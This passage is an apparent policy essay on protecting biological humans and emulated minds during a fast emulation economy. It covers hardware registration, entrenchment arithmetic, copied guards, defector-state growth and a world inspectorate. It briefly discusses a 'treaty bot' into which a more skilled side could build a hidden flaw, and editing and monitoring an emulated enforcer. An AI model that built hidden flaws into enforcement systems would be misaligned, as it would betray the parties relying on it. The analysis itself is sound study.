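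Governments could therefore start by registering computers while each emulation still fills a data centre and only a few factories make the chips. New machines could carry devices that report what they run. Registration would miss machines that firms had bought earlier. If the stock of hardware doubled every month, those machines would make up only about a thousandth of it after ten months, but a thousandth of a very large stock could still run millions of emulated people.

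The owner of an unregistered server could do anything to the emulations on it without anyone outside knowing. Emulations in that position can't strike, march or overthrow a government, which removes one of the reasons governments have for respecting people's rights. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even if the law let inspectors into private computers, wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

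Some copies would also be hard to punish. Legal punishment relies on people fearing prison or death, but a copy who gladly ends her life for her family's goals fears neither. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that courts might have to act against the goals, or against whoever created the copies. A court could, for example, confiscate a family's hardware or forbid further copying from its saved files. This would be hard if the family had spread over many countries, since no single state could shut it down.

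### Constitutions

A constitution can make a rule difficult to change by requiring more than a simple majority. This gains very little time against a population that keeps doubling. If every emulation can vote and they all vote together, the number of doublings they need beyond equal numbers to reach a fraction q of the electorate is

log₂(q / (1 − q))

Once emulations are as numerous as humans, they need one more doubling to reach two-thirds of the combined population, 1.6 doublings to reach three-quarters and 6.6 to reach 99 percent. If their number doubles every month, even a rule that required a 99 percent share would delay them by less than seven months.

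A separate veto for biological voters, as with Hughes's two chambers, would work better because it doesn't weaken as the number of emulations grows. But police and courts would still have to respect it. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids denying anyone the vote because of race. Its text never changed, but those in power stopped enforcing it, and Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to keep most Black citizens from voting for decades, until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

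Entrenchment also preserves mistakes. The people writing the first rules would never have met an emulation, so they might set a quota far too low or define a person in a way that excluded most of those who needed protection. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific, permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's will to reverse them. It would be safer to entrench a few broad guarantees, such as secure property and protection from torture, and leave emulation speeds, tax rates and quotas to ordinary law.

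### Guards who never change their minds

The Fifteenth Amendment lacked officials who kept enforcing it, and emulations could fill that role. A government could find someone who sincerely believes in minority rights and staff the police and courts with copies of her, regularly restoring the copies to their original state so that their loyalties never drift. Shulman imagines one such officer for every resident. That would double the number of emulations, while one for every hundred residents would add only about 1 percent.

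Both sides would have to trust these officers. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a "treaty bot", a digital mind that enforces an agreement, and worry that the more skilled side could build a hidden flaw into it. One solution is for the less skilled side, probably biological humans, to design the bot and the more skilled side to inspect it, as long as the less skilled side can design one that is good enough. Emulation makes this easier because humans could choose a person with a long public record to emulate instead of designing a mind.

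Guards copied from one person would share the same weaknesses. Someone who stole one copy could privately try millions of arguments, bribes and threats on it until one worked, then use that one on the whole force. Copying several very different people would reduce this risk. The method is also dangerous because it works equally well for any cause. A dictator could staff his police with copies of his most devoted follower, and his opponents could not count on them to lose faith in him.

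### Choosing the first emulations

If copies of about a thousand people end up doing most of the work, the character of those thousand matters a great deal. Shulman suggests that humanity's best chance may be to select, test and educate the first emulations so that they are benevolent. Few other measures would affect so many later minds with so little effort.

A good beginning might last long enough to matter. Suppose 99 percent of emulations start out in families that respect human rights and double every month, while the other 1 percent ignore those rights and double 10 percent more often. The second group would be only about 5 percent of the total after two years, and would take five and a half years to reach half. If the emulation era is as short as Hanson thinks, selection for faster growth wouldn't have time to undo the good beginning. But emulations running at 1,000 times human speed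 would experience those five and a half years as 5,500, and the well-chosen families could change their own minds long before the second group outnumbered them.

Nobody may be able to choose who is emulated. Companies would copy whoever earned the most, and a committee that picked people for their wisdom would face protests from people unlike those it chose. A group selected for skill in philosophy, for instance, would probably have a far higher share of atheists than the world population, and religious people would have good reason to object to that group founding a new civilisation.

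In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley warns that superhuman abilities could turn even a well-chosen, very moral person into an autocrat who manages everybody else's life. He also argues that a virtual palace and virtual servants would not satisfy a digital tyrant, because dictators want security, admiration and obedience as well. They almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

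### Workers who expect to need the same protection

Protections would be more secure if working emulations wanted them for themselves. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, Hanson argues that emulations would always need enforceable property rights, if only to stop other families of copies from robbing or enslaving them. Once courts and police exist for that purpose, using them to settle matters between copies of one person costs little more.

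Protections are easier to keep if they look like ordinary property, such as an endowment paid in advance, than if they depend on each new generation's consent, as a tax-funded pension does. Workers who own shares in the same fund as a retired emulation or a biological human lose money if somebody loots it, but they gain by cancelling a yearly payment that comes from their taxes.

Hanson's institutions would not necessarily include a right to retire. In the same post, he expects emulations to accept the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. One of those terms is that life ends when they can no longer pay for it, and courts that enforce contracts faithfully would enforce that term.

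Workers might also fear setting a precedent, like the short people in Hanson's 1994 example. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes 100 people with equal shares of an economy in which larger groups grow faster. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 far behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to exclude the first 49.

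Forethought also explains how such caution can fail. A group may share an ideology that gives it a natural place to stop, or its members may find a reliable way to promise not to turn on each other. Emulations could easily turn on biological humans and stop there, and guards who never change their minds could make the emulations' promise to each other reliable.

### A state that breaks ranks

Suppose most of the world adopts strict limits on copying, and its economy doubles once a year. One jurisdiction with a tenth of the world economy refuses, and doubles every month. If it starts with a share s of the world economy and doubles every d months while the rest doubles every D months, it catches up with all the others combined after

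log₂((1 − s) / s) / (1/d − 1/D) months

If an economy starts with 10 percent of the world economy and doubles every month while the rest doubles every year, it reaches half of the world economy in about three and a half months. It already has 28 percent after two months. Few governments could negotiate a joint response in that time, let alone ratify one.

The result depends far more on how much the protection slows growth than on the defector's size. The table assumes the defector doubles every month.

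| The rest of the world doubles every | Defector starts with 10 percent | Defector starts with 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.5 months | 7.2 months |
| 2 months | 6.3 months | 13 months |
| 1.1 months | 35 months | 73 months |

A protection that made each doubling take 10 percent longer would leave the rest of the world almost three years to respond, which may be longer than the whole era. Prepaid slow retirement could slow doubling this little during a boom, because it adds only about 11 percent to the cost of a ten-hour copy, but a strict quota on copies would slow it more. This is partly why cheap protections are easier to keep.

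An embargo would hardly help unless it stopped the defector's growth, because the defector could soon make up a temporary loss. Forethought points out that no country can make advanced chips alone, and that countries which suddenly stopped trading would suffer badly. As an illustration, it supposes that everyone's output falls to a third. If only the defector's output fell that far and then went back to doubling every month, the defector would catch up after 5.2 months instead of 3.5. To stop the growth itself, an embargo could, for example, cut off machines the defector can't build, such as those that print the finest circuits on chips. Shortages of land and power might also keep one small territory from doubling its output every month for long.

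The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Countries that fall behind can copy the leader's discoveries, so a leader could outgrow everyone else only with a large, coordinated effort to keep them secret. A commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay, replies that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did all the sensitive work, because there would be no human employees to leak them and no jobs for human spies to take. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough lead could outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Emulated employees would leak more than AI systems because they are people, and one who wanted to defect could send out a copy of herself.

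In this case, however, the spread of technology doesn't preserve the protection, because the rest of the world is growing slowly due to legal restrictions rather than a lack of knowledge. The quickest way for it to catch up is to repeal them. Shulman expected that other nations might drop their rules to avoid falling behind, or that the less regulated nation might spread its values as it grew, perhaps by force.

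Countries could prepare by making one country's win less disastrous for the rest. In a 2008 post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that make competition less lopsided, including shared technical standards, dependence on each other's supplies, and competitors who own large stakes in one another. If people everywhere owned a good part of the defector's chip factories, they would get richer as that country grew, and their governments would feel less pressure to copy its laws. But their shares would be only as safe as property is in the defecting country.

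### A world authority

A world authority able to inspect every computer would remove the need to match a defector. Shulman argues that emulations could create such an authority more easily than biological humans could, by extending his joint inspection teams to more and more governments.

Hanson doubts that things would go so far. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he observes that evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty within a body or a team, but much less on a larger scale. The parts of a big system adapt to different conditions, so their skills and values diverge. Restoring every copy from a single saved mind would keep them the same, but it would slow innovation, because there may be no way to merge what the copies have learned in different jobs. He grants only that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than humans do.

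These are good reasons to doubt that one copy family would run the whole economy, but weaker reasons to doubt a world inspectorate. Inspectors don't have to innovate much, and they are useful because they stay the same. The residents they inspect can have any values, as long as they can't hide a data centre. The harder problem is getting powerful governments to accept inspection, and Shulman's methods help only after they have agreed.

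Any body strong enough to protect biological humans forever could also take everything they have. Bostrom and Shulman fear that the same techniques would make despots harder to overthrow, and want several independent groups to share control of any digital police or army, with precautions against a coup. Those groups would need to include biological humans with a real power to refuse, which again raises the problem of how a tiny minority could keep that power. But the minority would only have to keep it in one institution, rather than in every country at once.

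Dearnaley would leave the policing to a trustworthy AI. In case nobody can build one, a reader of his essay proposed editing, monitoring and controlling an uploaded human instead, arguing that researchers with full access to an emulated brain could probably make it more trustworthy than an unfamiliar neural network. The reader admitted that this amounts to enslaving a human mind, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. Setting up a system of emulation rights this way would require breaking the system's own rules.

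### If AI workers come first

If AI systems do much of the world's work before anyone emulates a human brain, governments will already have laws about digital workers, and the first emulations will have to live under them.

Inspection is the most useful thing that emulation policy could take from AI regulation. If concern about AI leads governments to learn how to register large computers and check what runs on them, the same methods will find hidden emulations. Building an inspection system takes years, and an emulation boom might not leave enough time to start from nothing.

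Laws about AI could either give emulations rights or deny them. Legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, for practical reasons that don't depend on whether the systems feel anything. An emulation could use the same rights to hold its own retirement endowment. But state laws that deny personhood to AI or software could leave emulations with no rights at all, even if lawmakers were only thinking about chatbots. Courts might also act before legislatures do. A single ruling that an existing statute covers digital minds could immediately create duties about wages and contracts, and would be hard to undo.

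Public opinion may move too slowly for a fast transition. In 2025 Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad published forecasts by experts on digital minds (computer systems that can have experiences). The experts expected that within ten years of the first such minds, about half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for them, and about a third would support civil rights. Ten years is soon enough if emulations double every year, but if they double every month, the public would have to get used to the idea of protecting digital minds beforehand, by living with AI.

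Experience with AI could also lead people to accept the wrong rules for emulations. A company can design an AI worker that doesn't mind being owned, copied or switched off, and the law may come to treat doing these things to software as normal. But an emulation keeps the wishes of the person it came from, who very likely would have objected. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings have the same moral status if they function the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This principle gives a faithful emulation the same moral status as the person it copies, while an AI's status depends on how it functions and what conscious experience it has, if any. The principle still allows different rules on reproduction, since emulations can be copied much more easily than humans can have children.

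Cheap AI labour would also make copying human workers less profitable, leaving little reason to do it, so emulations might remain few instead of outnumbering biological humans and, like them, depend on savings. Both groups would then have a strong reason to defend the same property laws, and neither would be numerous enough to do so alone.
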